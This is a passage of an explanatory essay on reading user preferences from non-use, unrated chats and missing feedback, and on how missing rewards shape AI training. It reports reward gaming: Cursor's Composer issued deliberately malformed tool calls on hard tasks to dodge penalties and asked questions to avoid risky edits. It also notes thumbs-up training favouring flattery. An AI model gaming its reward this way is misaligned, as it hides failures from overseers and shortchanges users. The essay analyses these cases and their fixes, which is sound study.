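Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. During the visit, each item has a chance p of pulling the user straight on to the next, whether or not the reflective self wants to continue. Let v be the average value of an item while the user is still interested, W the value of doing something else with the time, and q the chance after each item that the user is still interested. The expected benefit of a visit is

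(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

The first part is the gain from items the user wants to see, and the second is the loss from staying too long. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 80%, so that the user wants five items on average.

| Chance that an item pulls the user on (p) | Average items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

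As the content gets harder to put down, visits become longer and the user benefits less. Visits are longest when p is about 71%, where the benefit reaches zero. Just beyond that point, the user quits. A developer who treats longer visits as a sign of satisfaction would see steady improvement and then be puzzled when the user suddenly left.

In this model, staying away is better evidence of what the person wants on reflection than another hour of use, because the impulsive self doesn't affect the decision to visit. But it doesn't reveal what they thought of the content, since someone who found every item dull (v below 1) would stay away too. To distinguish people who liked the content from those who didn't, the developer could offer everyone who left a version that stops after five items. Only those who had liked the content would have a reason to return. The model is purely theoretical, and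 Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result depends on the content. When more engaging material is also more valuable, longer visits and happier users go together up to a point.

People can also deliberately use something and still wish it didn't exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment in which US college students put a price on giving up social media for four weeks. The students wanted about $59 on average to leave TikTok while others kept using it, but they were willing to pay about $28 to have most other students leave too. For Instagram, the figures were about $47 and $10. The researchers call this a collective trap, in which many students used the apps partly because being the only one absent was worse than being there.

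The $59 reflects a real preference, but only for being on TikTok over being left out. Nobody could choose a campus without TikTok on their own, so no record of individual use could show that they wanted one. The same might be true of an employee who uses AI to write reports only because everyone else's reports have become longer. Finding out would require asking the employee what the whole group should do.

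### Should an AI system act on revealed preferences?

Developers might want an AI system to infer what people want from their behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) sees some merit in this because behaviour is easy to observe and a system that learned from it could respond to new situations without waiting for instructions. Gabriel still argues against making revealed preferences the goal.

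Some objections are practical. Many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and choosing between them requires debatable assumptions about how rational people are. An employee who never uses the summariser could dislike it, distrust it or enjoy taking notes. Behaviour also reveals little about rare situations. Months of watching someone decline medical advice from a chatbot wouldn't show whether they would want it in an emergency.

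Gabriel's deeper objection is that even an accurate record of people's preferences may be a poor guide to what an AI system should do, for three reasons. People sometimes want things that harm them, because they are addicted or don't know the consequences. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. And people adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may learn to want less.

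Non-use is particularly hard to interpret when people's preferences have adapted to a tool's faults. If a speech recogniser has never understood somebody's accent, they may stop trying voice tools and sincerely say they don't want one. A developer who respects this preference will have no reason to fix the fault that caused it.

Gabriel considers asking what people would want if they were informed and rational, but notes that a well-informed person can still wish to harm others. He favours principles that combine people's preferences and intentions with their interests and with moral limits. That leaves the difficult question of who should choose the principles, and a revealed-preference theorist could reply that behaviour at least comes from the people concerned. Behaviour can still be useful evidence despite these objections, but a system that relies on it needs another standard for deciding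 when to act on it.

### Answers without a preference behind them

So far we have assumed that people have a preference, even if their behaviour hides it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption for the ratings that developers use to train AI models. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion, and call such answers non-attitudes. People may also form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

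Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they differed by that much in 36%. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

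The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as views formed on the spot, 9% as errors such as careless reading, and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% does not mean that most ratings reflect no real preference. The classification also depended partly on a judgment about whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so a greeting was always likely to count as a non-attitude. Some of the inconsistency may come from inattention, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

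Inconsistent ratings can still change the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better model.

A user who ignores the rating buttons may have no opinion. If asked a follow-up question, that user could answer yes or no arbitrarily, so the question should include "no opinion" as an answer. Asking some users again a few weeks later would show how many of the yes or no answers were stable.

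### Tests for an act of non-use

Before treating non-use as a preference, an analyst should check several things.

| Test | Evidence that would help | Someone who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| They could have used it and were free to refuse | Access records; questions about pressure from managers | An employee whose boss disapproves of the tool |
| They had it in mind | Use in a random group that gets a prominent reminder | Someone who starts typing out of habit |
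| They understood it | Use after a demonstration that corrects mistaken beliefs | Someone who thinks it records them secretly |
| They made an active choice | Their answer when nothing is preselected | Someone who left a default in place |
| Their answer is stable | The same question later, in different words | Someone with no opinion who answers to be helpful |
| They would choose the same on reflection | What they say they want, away from the moment of use | Someone who avoids a tool on impulse and later regrets it |
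| Their reason is the tool itself | Their choice when the price, the terms or other people's use changes | Someone who would use it if their colleagues did |

Suppose 400 employees don't use the meeting summariser. The company demonstrates it to all of them, then asks them to choose between the summariser and their own minutes, with nothing preselected and "no opinion" as a third answer. In response, 150 choose the summariser, 160 choose their own minutes and 90 have no opinion. A month later the company asks again in different words, and 130 of the 160 choose their own minutes again. The company now has reasonable evidence that 130 people, about a third of the non-users, prefer to write their own minutes. To learn whether they object to the summariser itself, it would still have to ask them what would change their minds, or offer some of them a version with different terms.

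## Reading satisfaction from conversations that carry no rating

Most chatbot users don't rate their conversations, but they still leave more evidence of what they think than people who never use a chatbot. They may complain, say thanks, ask for a rewrite, linger over a paragraph or close the window. Developers use all of these signals as substitutes for ratings, but each one leaves some users out.

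### Sorting messages into praise and complaints

The simplest method is to have a language model read each follow-up message and label it satisfied, dissatisfied or neither. The results vary a lot. By mid-2025, positive follow-ups from ChatGPT users were more than four times as common as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). But *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5% of 88,920 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older GPT models. The models, users and labelling rules all differed, so the two ratios aren't really comparable. Neither ratio measures the share of all conversations that satisfied users, since 83% of the WildChat conversations had neither label.

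The labels are also unreliable. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 109 conversations and marked every message that contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of those messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. The labels also depend on how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing a question or asking for more detail as negative feedback, and by that standard 109 of the 111 messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback, very little of it positive. But people who send that many messages may be interested in the topic rather than struggling to get an answer.

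Even sincere praise can mislead. Messages that led users to praise the model were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found examples of users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

### Turning the next message into a training signal

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* avoids labels altogether by comparing the probability of each word in an answer with and without the user's next message. After the message arrives, the system shows the model the original prompt again with the message added, and recalculates the probabilities for the old answer. Training then makes a word more likely if its probability went up and less likely if it went down. The size of the adjustment depends on

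log(probability with the later message / probability without it).

Here are some invented figures for the user who asked for only YES or NO and got a full sentence.

| Word in the answer | User's next message | Probability without it | Probability with it | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | Complaint about the extra words | 60% | 66% | 0.10 |
| "water" | Complaint about the extra words | 40% | 2% | −3.00 |
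| "water" | Unrelated sum | 40% | 41% | 0.02 |

Training makes "water" much less likely and barely changes the probability of "YES". An unrelated message has almost no effect because it doesn't help the model answer the earlier prompt. If someone asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 × 4 is, the second question has no bearing on how to write the email. The probabilities hardly change, so their ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. The developer therefore doesn't have to filter out irrelevant messages.

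It also means the method can't tell whether a user who moved on liked the email or hated it. The researchers found that a change of topic sometimes produced a weakly positive signal, so the method might even count politely giving up on one task and starting another as faint approval.

The gains were modest. After training on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for their feedback, the open model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general helpfulness and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard maths and coding questions. Training it instead on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised the first score to 50.7 and lowered the second to 13.4.

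The selected set originally had about 20,000 conversations, but the researchers dropped 6,000 because they consisted of one question and one answer. The other 14,000 contained about 50,000 answers with a follow-up message. If each of these conversations also ended with an answer, another 14,000 answers had no follow-up. In total, the model learned nothing from about 20,000 of 70,000 answers, or 29%, including the last answer in every conversation, which is often the one that solved the problem or made the user give up.

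### Learning mainly from complaints

Complaints outnumbered praise in WildChat, so Wang and colleagues built a training method, DRIFT, that uses complaints. For each answer that a user complained about, DRIFT shows the current model the complaint and tells it to write a better answer. Training then makes the new answer more likely relative to the old one. The model writes new answers in each round, so they can improve as the model does.

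DRIFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users, from 48.7 to 51.7. A rival method that used answers that drew satisfied replies as its good examples lowered the score to 37.9 after two rounds. This suggests that complaints are better training material than praise, although the methods also differed in other ways.

The proof that DRIFT improves a model assumes that the new answer is better often enough, but nobody checks this. The method also learns only from users who were unhappy and wrote back to say so. The training data leaves out users who got an equally bad answer and closed the window, as well as everyone whose answer was fine.

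### Whether the feedback improves answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful, beyond the fact that someone complained. They took answers that had drawn negative feedback in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people compare models. GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements for each answer, one from the original question alone and one that also took account of the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models on one set of replacements or the other. These are the results for WildChat:

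| Model | Short questions, complaint ignored | Short questions, complaint used | Long questions, complaint ignored | Long questions, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The short questions came from the MT-Bench test and the long, complex ones from WildBench, which uses a different scale. Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. With LMSYS data, both models again did worse on long questions, and only Vicuna improved on short ones. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the long questions already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to supply what people left unsaid may follow explicit instructions less closely.

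Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, instead attribute the results to the language models that graded the answers in both of those tests. A model that can't detect the problem a user complained about will give no credit for fixing it. To test this, they planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial condition. They then had models revise the answers with and without feedback on what was wrong. They ran the same comparison with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

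| Model revising the answer | Source of the problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer when only feedback led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted error | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real conversation | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted error | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real conversation | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback solved the problem and the one made without it didn't. The judge, a stronger Gemini model, should have chosen the first every time, but it often called a tie or chose the wrong answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that users notice things that models don't, and that a model tends to misjudge the same problems it can't fix without help.

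"Can not detect" is a bit strong, because the judge chose the original answer at least 96% of the time when the researchers paired it with a copy that differed only in the planted error. The judge seems to miss an error when the two answers also differ in style and layout, and the 55% was measured on errors that Gemini 3 Flash had already failed to find. The 34% is less certain, because a human annotator and the automatic check often disagreed about whether a real user's problem had been solved.

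The experiment was also about revising answers, while Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new questions. Biased judging is a plausible reason for the poor WildBench scores, but it would also have to explain why the same judge's scores improved on MT-Bench. Either way, the result is another reason to use replies from real users to correct an AI judge.

### Mouse and eye movements

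Users who write nothing still move the mouse and look at the screen. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and gaze about ten times a second while 59 paid online workers asked chatbots 1,336 questions. For 695 of the questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers then trained models to predict the choice from measurements such as how far down each answer the worker had read and for how long.

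| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% |
| Selected measurements, without mouse movements | 61% |
| Selected measurements, without eye movements | 63% |
| Selected measurements, with both | 64% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. People tended to spend longer on the answer they liked and to read more of it. Mouse tracking was especially useful for long answers, probably because people had to scroll. With short answers, the pointer often stayed still while their eyes moved.

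The rise from 55% to 64% probably overstates the gain a little, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the questions they later tested on. When they used every measurement, accuracy was 61%.

Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small language models. An AI judge scored the models' answers on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.12 points after training with predictions from text, and by 0.35 points when the predictions also used mouse movements. Adding eye movements cut the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy.

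This method could reach many people who never write back, but the study doesn't show how well it would work for them. The workers had to ask at least three questions, spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, so nobody could glance at a reply and leave. People on phones have no mouse, and many others would refuse to let a chatbot track their eyes. The measurements also predict which of two answers someone prefers, and a person can prefer one answer even when both are useless.

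### Knowing when not to judge

A developer doesn't have to interpret every reaction. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a system learns only from clear ones. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp compared several judges over 127 simulated runs, most lasting two weeks and some a year.

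In the first set of tasks, the model had to buy products in an online shop for a simulated customer. When it trained on purchases that had truly gone well, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When it trained on its own judgments of its work, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell back to 27 by day 14.

Kongsilp also built a separate model to score the customer's reaction. An early version failed because the customers were polite. One asked for a pair of loafers, got nothing, and said "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. The scoring model gave this the top score. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night and soon stopped buying anything.

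The next version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, silence and moving on without comment don't count. It judges whether the verdict is good or bad only if the reaction passes this first check. If the reader isn't confident enough about either judgement, it abstains and the model learns nothing from that reaction. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and give-ups misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also lowered the share of plain acceptances recognised from 70% to 59%.

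Four of the five runs with this reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after training on a single conversation in which the user politely gave up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for the model trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts to learn from caused the decline.

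The second set of tasks involved customer service for an airline and a shop, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true successes also lowered the share, to 13%, so training on failed conversations was not the only cause of the decline.

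Before any of this training, the reader approved 30% of failed airline conversations and only 6% of successful ones. This may be because some airline requests should have been refused, and customers don't usually thank an agent for refusing.

Kongsilp draws two rules from these results. A system should trust a user's judgment only where the user can check the answer, and it should make no inference when a reaction is unclear. A user can test a spreadsheet formula but usually can't check whether two medicines are safe together, so thanks for an answer about the medicines show that it sounded convincing. For questions like that, the developer needs another check, such as a pharmacist's review.

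The customers were all simulated and the models were small. The instructions for labelling the second reader's training data also included an example almost identical to the loafers customer's farewell, so the fall to 1.0% isn't an independent test. The rules still seem sound, but abstaining limits the training data to conversations with people who speak plainly.

### When the conversation just stops

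When a conversation ends after an answer, the user may have got what they needed, given up, been interrupted or gone to ask somewhere else, among other possibilities. Call centres that moved to text messaging have the same problem. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and Goldberg (2023), in *Silent Abandonment in Contact Centers*, point out that when customers leave without saying so, a company can't reliably measure how many gave up or how long they were willing to wait.

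Other parts of the log can help a developer judge whether the user was satisfied with an unrated conversation. Suppose 1,000 conversations stop after an answer, and the developer knows from a survey what happened in each case.

| What happened | Conversations | Copied part of the answer | Asked about it again within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got what they needed | 600 | 240 | 12 |
| Gave up | 200 | 10 | 40 |
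| Was interrupted | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Went elsewhere | 100 | 20 | 5 |

If a user copied something, there is an 86% chance (240 out of 280) that the answer met their need. If they asked again within a day, the chance is only 10%, and the conversation most likely ended because they were interrupted. Both signs are informative, but most conversations (603 of the 1,000, assuming no user did both) show neither. Of these, 348, or 58%, ended because the user had what they needed, which is close to the 60% we started with.

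More detailed evidence can separate some of the readings:

- **Got what they needed:** the user stayed long enough to read the answer, or their next request builds on it. If they asked for a packing list and return to ask about airport parking, the list was probably adequate.
- **Gave up:** the user closed the window two seconds after a long answer appeared, or had already rephrased the question three times.
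- **Was interrupted:** the user stopped halfway through typing a reply, or later picked up the same conversation where it had left off.
- **Went elsewhere:** the best evidence is usually in another company's log, so the developer has to ask.

Time alone is a poor guide to whether a user was satisfied. Someone who asks how to bake bread may not know for three hours whether the answer was any good. If the system closes the conversation after 30 minutes and counts it as a success, it does so before the user can judge the answer.

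As with other silent users, the most reliable approach is to ask a random sample, including "I was interrupted" and "I used something else" among the possible answers. Asking them the next time they open the chatbot is convenient but misses those who never return. They probably include many of the people who gave up or went elsewhere, so the developer would need to contact some of them another way, such as by email. Until then, a conversation that stops without other evidence is an unclear reaction. Under Kongsilp's rule, the model shouldn't learn from it, but the developer should still include it when counting how many people used the system.

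### Who writes back

Follow-up messages, like ratings, come from only some users, and those users may not represent the rest. Suppose 10,000 people each get an answer, and 8,000 of them are satisfied. Satisfied people have little reason to write back, and only 400 of them (5%) say thanks. Of the 2,000 disappointed people, half are experienced users and half are beginners. Sharma and colleagues found in their interviews that beginners are more inclined to give up, so suppose that 10% of the beginners write back to correct the model, compared with 60% of the experienced users.

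The log then contains 400 messages of thanks and 700 complaints, which suggests that 36% of users were satisfied when the true figure is 80%. Experienced users sent 600 of the complaints (86%), although the model failed just as many beginners. A method that learns from complaints will therefore mostly address the problems of experienced users.

If the developer knows these rates, perhaps from a random survey, it can correct the imbalance by weighting each beginner's complaint by 10 and each experienced user's by 1.67. But this assumes that the 100 beginners who complained had the same problems as the 900 who didn't. Some of the 900 may have stayed silent because they couldn't explain what was wrong or didn't realize that an answer was false.

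## How the treatment of missing feedback changes a trained model

After a developer releases a model trained on usage data, the model's behaviour affects which feedback entries are blank in the next round of data. A code editor that suggests nothing can't get a rejection, and a chatbot that asks a question may get fewer ratings than one that gives an answer. Training gives every blank some value, even if the developer never chose one. If that value is higher than the feedback the model would otherwise get, training will make blanks more common.

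### What a zero means in Cursor Tab

Under Jackson and colleagues' simplified reward for Cursor's Tab model (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing), the model suggests an edit only if its chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%. If showing nothing were worth b instead of 0, the model would suggest an edit only if

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) > b, or p > 0.25 + b.

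If the reward for showing nothing were −0.10, the model would make suggestions with at least a 15% chance of acceptance. If the reward were 0.10, the minimum would be 35%. A reward of zero therefore assumes that showing nothing is as good as making a suggestion with a 25% chance of acceptance.

It also assumes that showing no suggestion always has the same value. A programmer who has stopped to think loses nothing when the editor shows no suggestion, but one who is about to rename a variable in 30 places could have saved several minutes with one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion, so the 25% figure is only an illustration.

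Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which makes an action more or less likely in proportion to its reward. In the simplest version, an acceptance makes a suggestion more likely, a rejection makes it less likely, and a blank has no direct effect. But the probabilities of all the options must add to 1, so when a rejection makes a suggestion less likely, showing nothing becomes more likely.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate (the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept) was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, because 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01.

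| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |
| Total reward | 50 | 106 |

The reward doubles although programmers accept almost the same number of suggestions. They see 213 fewer bad suggestions, which is a real improvement. But a developer who looked only at the acceptance rate or the reward might think the model had become much better at predicting edits.

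GitHub reports a similar pattern for its Copilot assistant in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*. GitHub compared each release with the version in use at the time. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the changes are relative and that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that were accepted.

| Release | Change in rate of showing suggestions | Change in acceptance rate | Implied change in accepted suggestions |
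|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

GitHub's November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, but programmers probably accepted fewer suggestions in total. GitHub had made the model offer suggestions less often because some developers complained of too many. Others wanted suggestions sooner, so no single value for missing feedback would have suited everyone.

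A model that has become too cautious may also have trouble recovering. Cursor trains Tab on reactions to its current version, and it takes one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the reactions. If that version hardly ever makes a certain kind of suggestion, the new data will contain hardly any reactions to that kind, even if programmers have started to want it. Showing a few withheld suggestions at random would help Cursor notice the change.

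### Discarded tool calls in Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, reads files and runs programs by issuing tool calls. Some calls are malformed and can't run, and Cursor originally discarded examples containing them from the training data. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to issue malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward.

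In the simplest policy gradient method, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one loses 1.

| | Chance that a real attempt succeeds | Average reward for a real attempt | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Hard task | 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

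On hard tasks, training makes real attempts less likely on average and has no direct effect on broken calls. Because the probabilities must sum to one, broken calls become more common as real attempts become less likely, even though the training data contains no examples of broken calls. With these rewards, the model gets a higher expected reward by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50%.

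Many training methods subtract an average score from each reward, so discarding an example has the same effect as giving it an average score. If the average covers all tasks, real attempts at hard tasks tend to score below it, so training still favors broken calls over them. If the average covers only the remaining attempts at the same task, the upward and downward adjustments to those attempts cancel out, and most of the incentive to make broken calls disappears.

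*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes the same imbalance in software that schedules factory work. The software blocks impossible actions, so training never makes the model less likely to choose them, as it does with permitted actions that turn out badly. This is harmless while the block stays in place, but Composer had no block to stop it from issuing a broken call.

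Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the table, this makes a real attempt the better option on both tasks. Broken calls can also spread for reasons other than evasion. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) at first answered each malformed call with an error message and let the model continue. After about 40 training steps, small models often collapsed into producing large numbers of malformed calls. A developer can look for evasion by checking whether broken calls cluster on hard tasks.

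### Questions in place of risky edits

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and changed the reward to stabilise its behaviour.

Questions need more careful treatment than broken calls because some are useful. If every question counted as a failure, the model would learn to guess what users meant. A developer could instead give a question the score of the edit that eventually follows, minus a small penalty for taking the user's time. In the example above, a question that raises the chance of success from 20% to 70% would score 0.4 minus the penalty, compared with −0.6 for guessing. A question that doesn't improve the edit would score slightly lower than guessing. The developer would still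 have to decide how to score a question if the user never replies.

The share of responses that contain edits can't show whether the model is asking too many questions or too few. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for this, including one with ambiguous requests and another with questions the model should answer without changing code. During training, Cursor also noticed that the model had started writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct such habits when needed.

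In a randomised comparison, training on user reactions improved Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its response delay fell by 10.3%. These results are for the whole training method, so they don't show how much the two fixes contributed. An edit may also stay in the code because nobody checked it, and users who give up without complaining aren't counted as dissatisfied.

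Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each attempt to exploit the reward in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible when users notice the problem and react to it, but they offer less protection against a model that learns to make its failures hard to see.

### Answers that run out of space

Developers often discard training examples because the answer reached the maximum length they had set and was cut off, which has nothing to do with users. Penalising such an answer might seem unfair, since it could have been correct if allowed to finish.

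In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when training on programming problems ignores these unfinished answers. The more of them the researchers ignored, the faster answers grew and the closer their length came to the limit. Ignoring 30% of the eligible ones made answers grow about as fast as ignoring them all. Longer answers were partly the goal, because hard problems can need them. But when every unfinished answer was ignored, performance rose quickly and then fell sharply. Ignoring only some, and none that repeated themselves, made training steadier and the final results better.

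Discarding examples can also leave too little data to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes using the same setting when many good answers were longer than the limit. The setting removed most of each batch, leaving too few attempts to compare, and the model stopped improving. The usual training statistics did not show why. Raising the length limit solved the problem, and a count of discarded examples would have revealed it sooner.

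### Assuming the best or the worst

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate symbol to mark an unseen reward as unknown, instead of recording it as zero. For example, if a supervisor leaves the room, the quality of the machine's work still matters, but the machine no longer gets a score. In this model, the machine's own actions can also affect whether it sees a reward, such as when it must press a button to turn on a monitor.

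The researchers illustrate the problem with a machine that can go in three directions. Going up leads to gold bars, and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the machine can never observe which. If it keeps treating unseen rewards as high, it will go left forever to try to find out what is there. The researchers' algorithm explores enough to find the rewards it can observe, then assumes the worst about the rest and takes the gold. They prove that the algorithm approaches the best policy for the worst case, even if some rewards are never visible.

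Assuming the worst about missing feedback leads to the fix Cursor used for broken tool calls, but it would be a poor rule for chatbot ratings because most good answers also go unrated. A chatbot penalized for every unrated answer would learn to seek ratings, whether or not its answers were helpful.

### Why Meta didn't train directly on thumbs-ups

Meta faced a related problem with the AI characters people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. The team trained smaller models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. They labelled an answer 1 if it got the reaction and 0 otherwise.

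The researchers concluded that these predictors were unsuitable for direct optimisation. Users often didn't rate a clarifying question but did rate the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up model favoured wordy answers over questions. Suppose 20% of users give a thumbs-up to an immediate answer, 2% to a question, and 30% to the answer that follows it. Asking first gives a better result, but a model that gets a separate score for each message will learn not to ask.

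Composer asked too many questions because getting no feedback was better than a likely penalty. A model that learns from thumbs-ups will instead ask too few, because getting no feedback means missing a possible thumbs-up.

Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. A model trained on these ratings may learn to associate approval with the friendly ending, even when people approved for another reason. Nie and colleagues compare this problem with the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

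The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied by task. It differed greatly between romantic role-play and image requests, so a predictor could do well by recognising the task without judging the answer. The predictors also relied too much on the mood of earlier messages.

Meta used comparisons by trained annotators as its main source of feedback. It used the models that predicted thumbs-ups and continuation only to help rank several candidate answers to the same prompt, and trained on the best. This limits the damage from a faulty predictor, because a bias towards one kind of task doesn't change how answers to the same prompt are ranked.

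The main reward model also failed with version 12. On users' conversations, it scored version 12's answers above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful releases. On internal test conversations, the figure was 43.7%. In a seven-day experiment with real users, the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) rose by 0.05%, and its depth (how much active users used them) fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

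Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to optimising too hard against the reward model, which led to answers it couldn't score reliably. The thumbs-up and continuation scores had also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, so they probably wouldn't have given much warning. The team now aims to keep the reward model's preference for a new version at about 60%, and below 65%. Engagement rose again in later versions, but this limit is only a rule of thumb because it is based largely on one failure.

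### When a small imbalance grows

Repeated training can turn a small difference in response rates into a large difference in service. Suppose an assistant summarises documents for 10,000 people and makes every summary the same length. The 5,000 people in group A want 100 words, and the 5,000 in group B want 300. After each round, the assistant asks how long summaries should be, and the developer sets the next length to the average reply.

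People who are poorly served take less interest in the question. Let m be the difference between the length they get and the length they want, divided by 200 words. The chance that they reply is

10% × e^(−3m²).

The first training data happens to include more replies from group A (55%) than from group B (45%), so the first summaries have 190 words.

| Round | Summary length | Group A's response rate | Group B's response rate |
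|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 words | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 178 words | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 156 words | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 130 words | 9.4% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 117 words | 9.8% | 0.8% |

Group B makes up half the users throughout, but by round 9 only 41 of its members reply, compared with 489 from group A. The total number of replies has risen from 474 to 530, so someone monitoring only the overall response rate would not notice the problem.

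The imbalance grows because people's willingness to reply falls steeply as the service gets worse. Near an even split, each round multiplies the imbalance by 3/2, which is half the exponent. If the exponent were 1, each round would halve the imbalance and the length would return to 200 words. Weighting each reply by the inverse of its group's response rate would also restore 200 words, but in round 9 each reply from group B would have to represent about 122 people.

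Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a similar loop in which people stop using a system that makes too many errors. In their model, for each group,

users next round = current users × share who stay + newcomers.

The developer then retrains the system to minimise its average error on the people still using it. In one example, half the users want the answer −1 and half want 1, and each person's error is the squared distance between the system's answer and the one they want. The fair compromise is 0, which gives everyone an error of 1. If the share of users who stay is e^(−error), about 37% of each group stays.

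Hashimoto and colleagues prove that such a compromise between k equal groups is unstable if a measure of how strongly the mix of users affects each group's error exceeds

k × (share who leave) / (rate at which staying falls as error rises).

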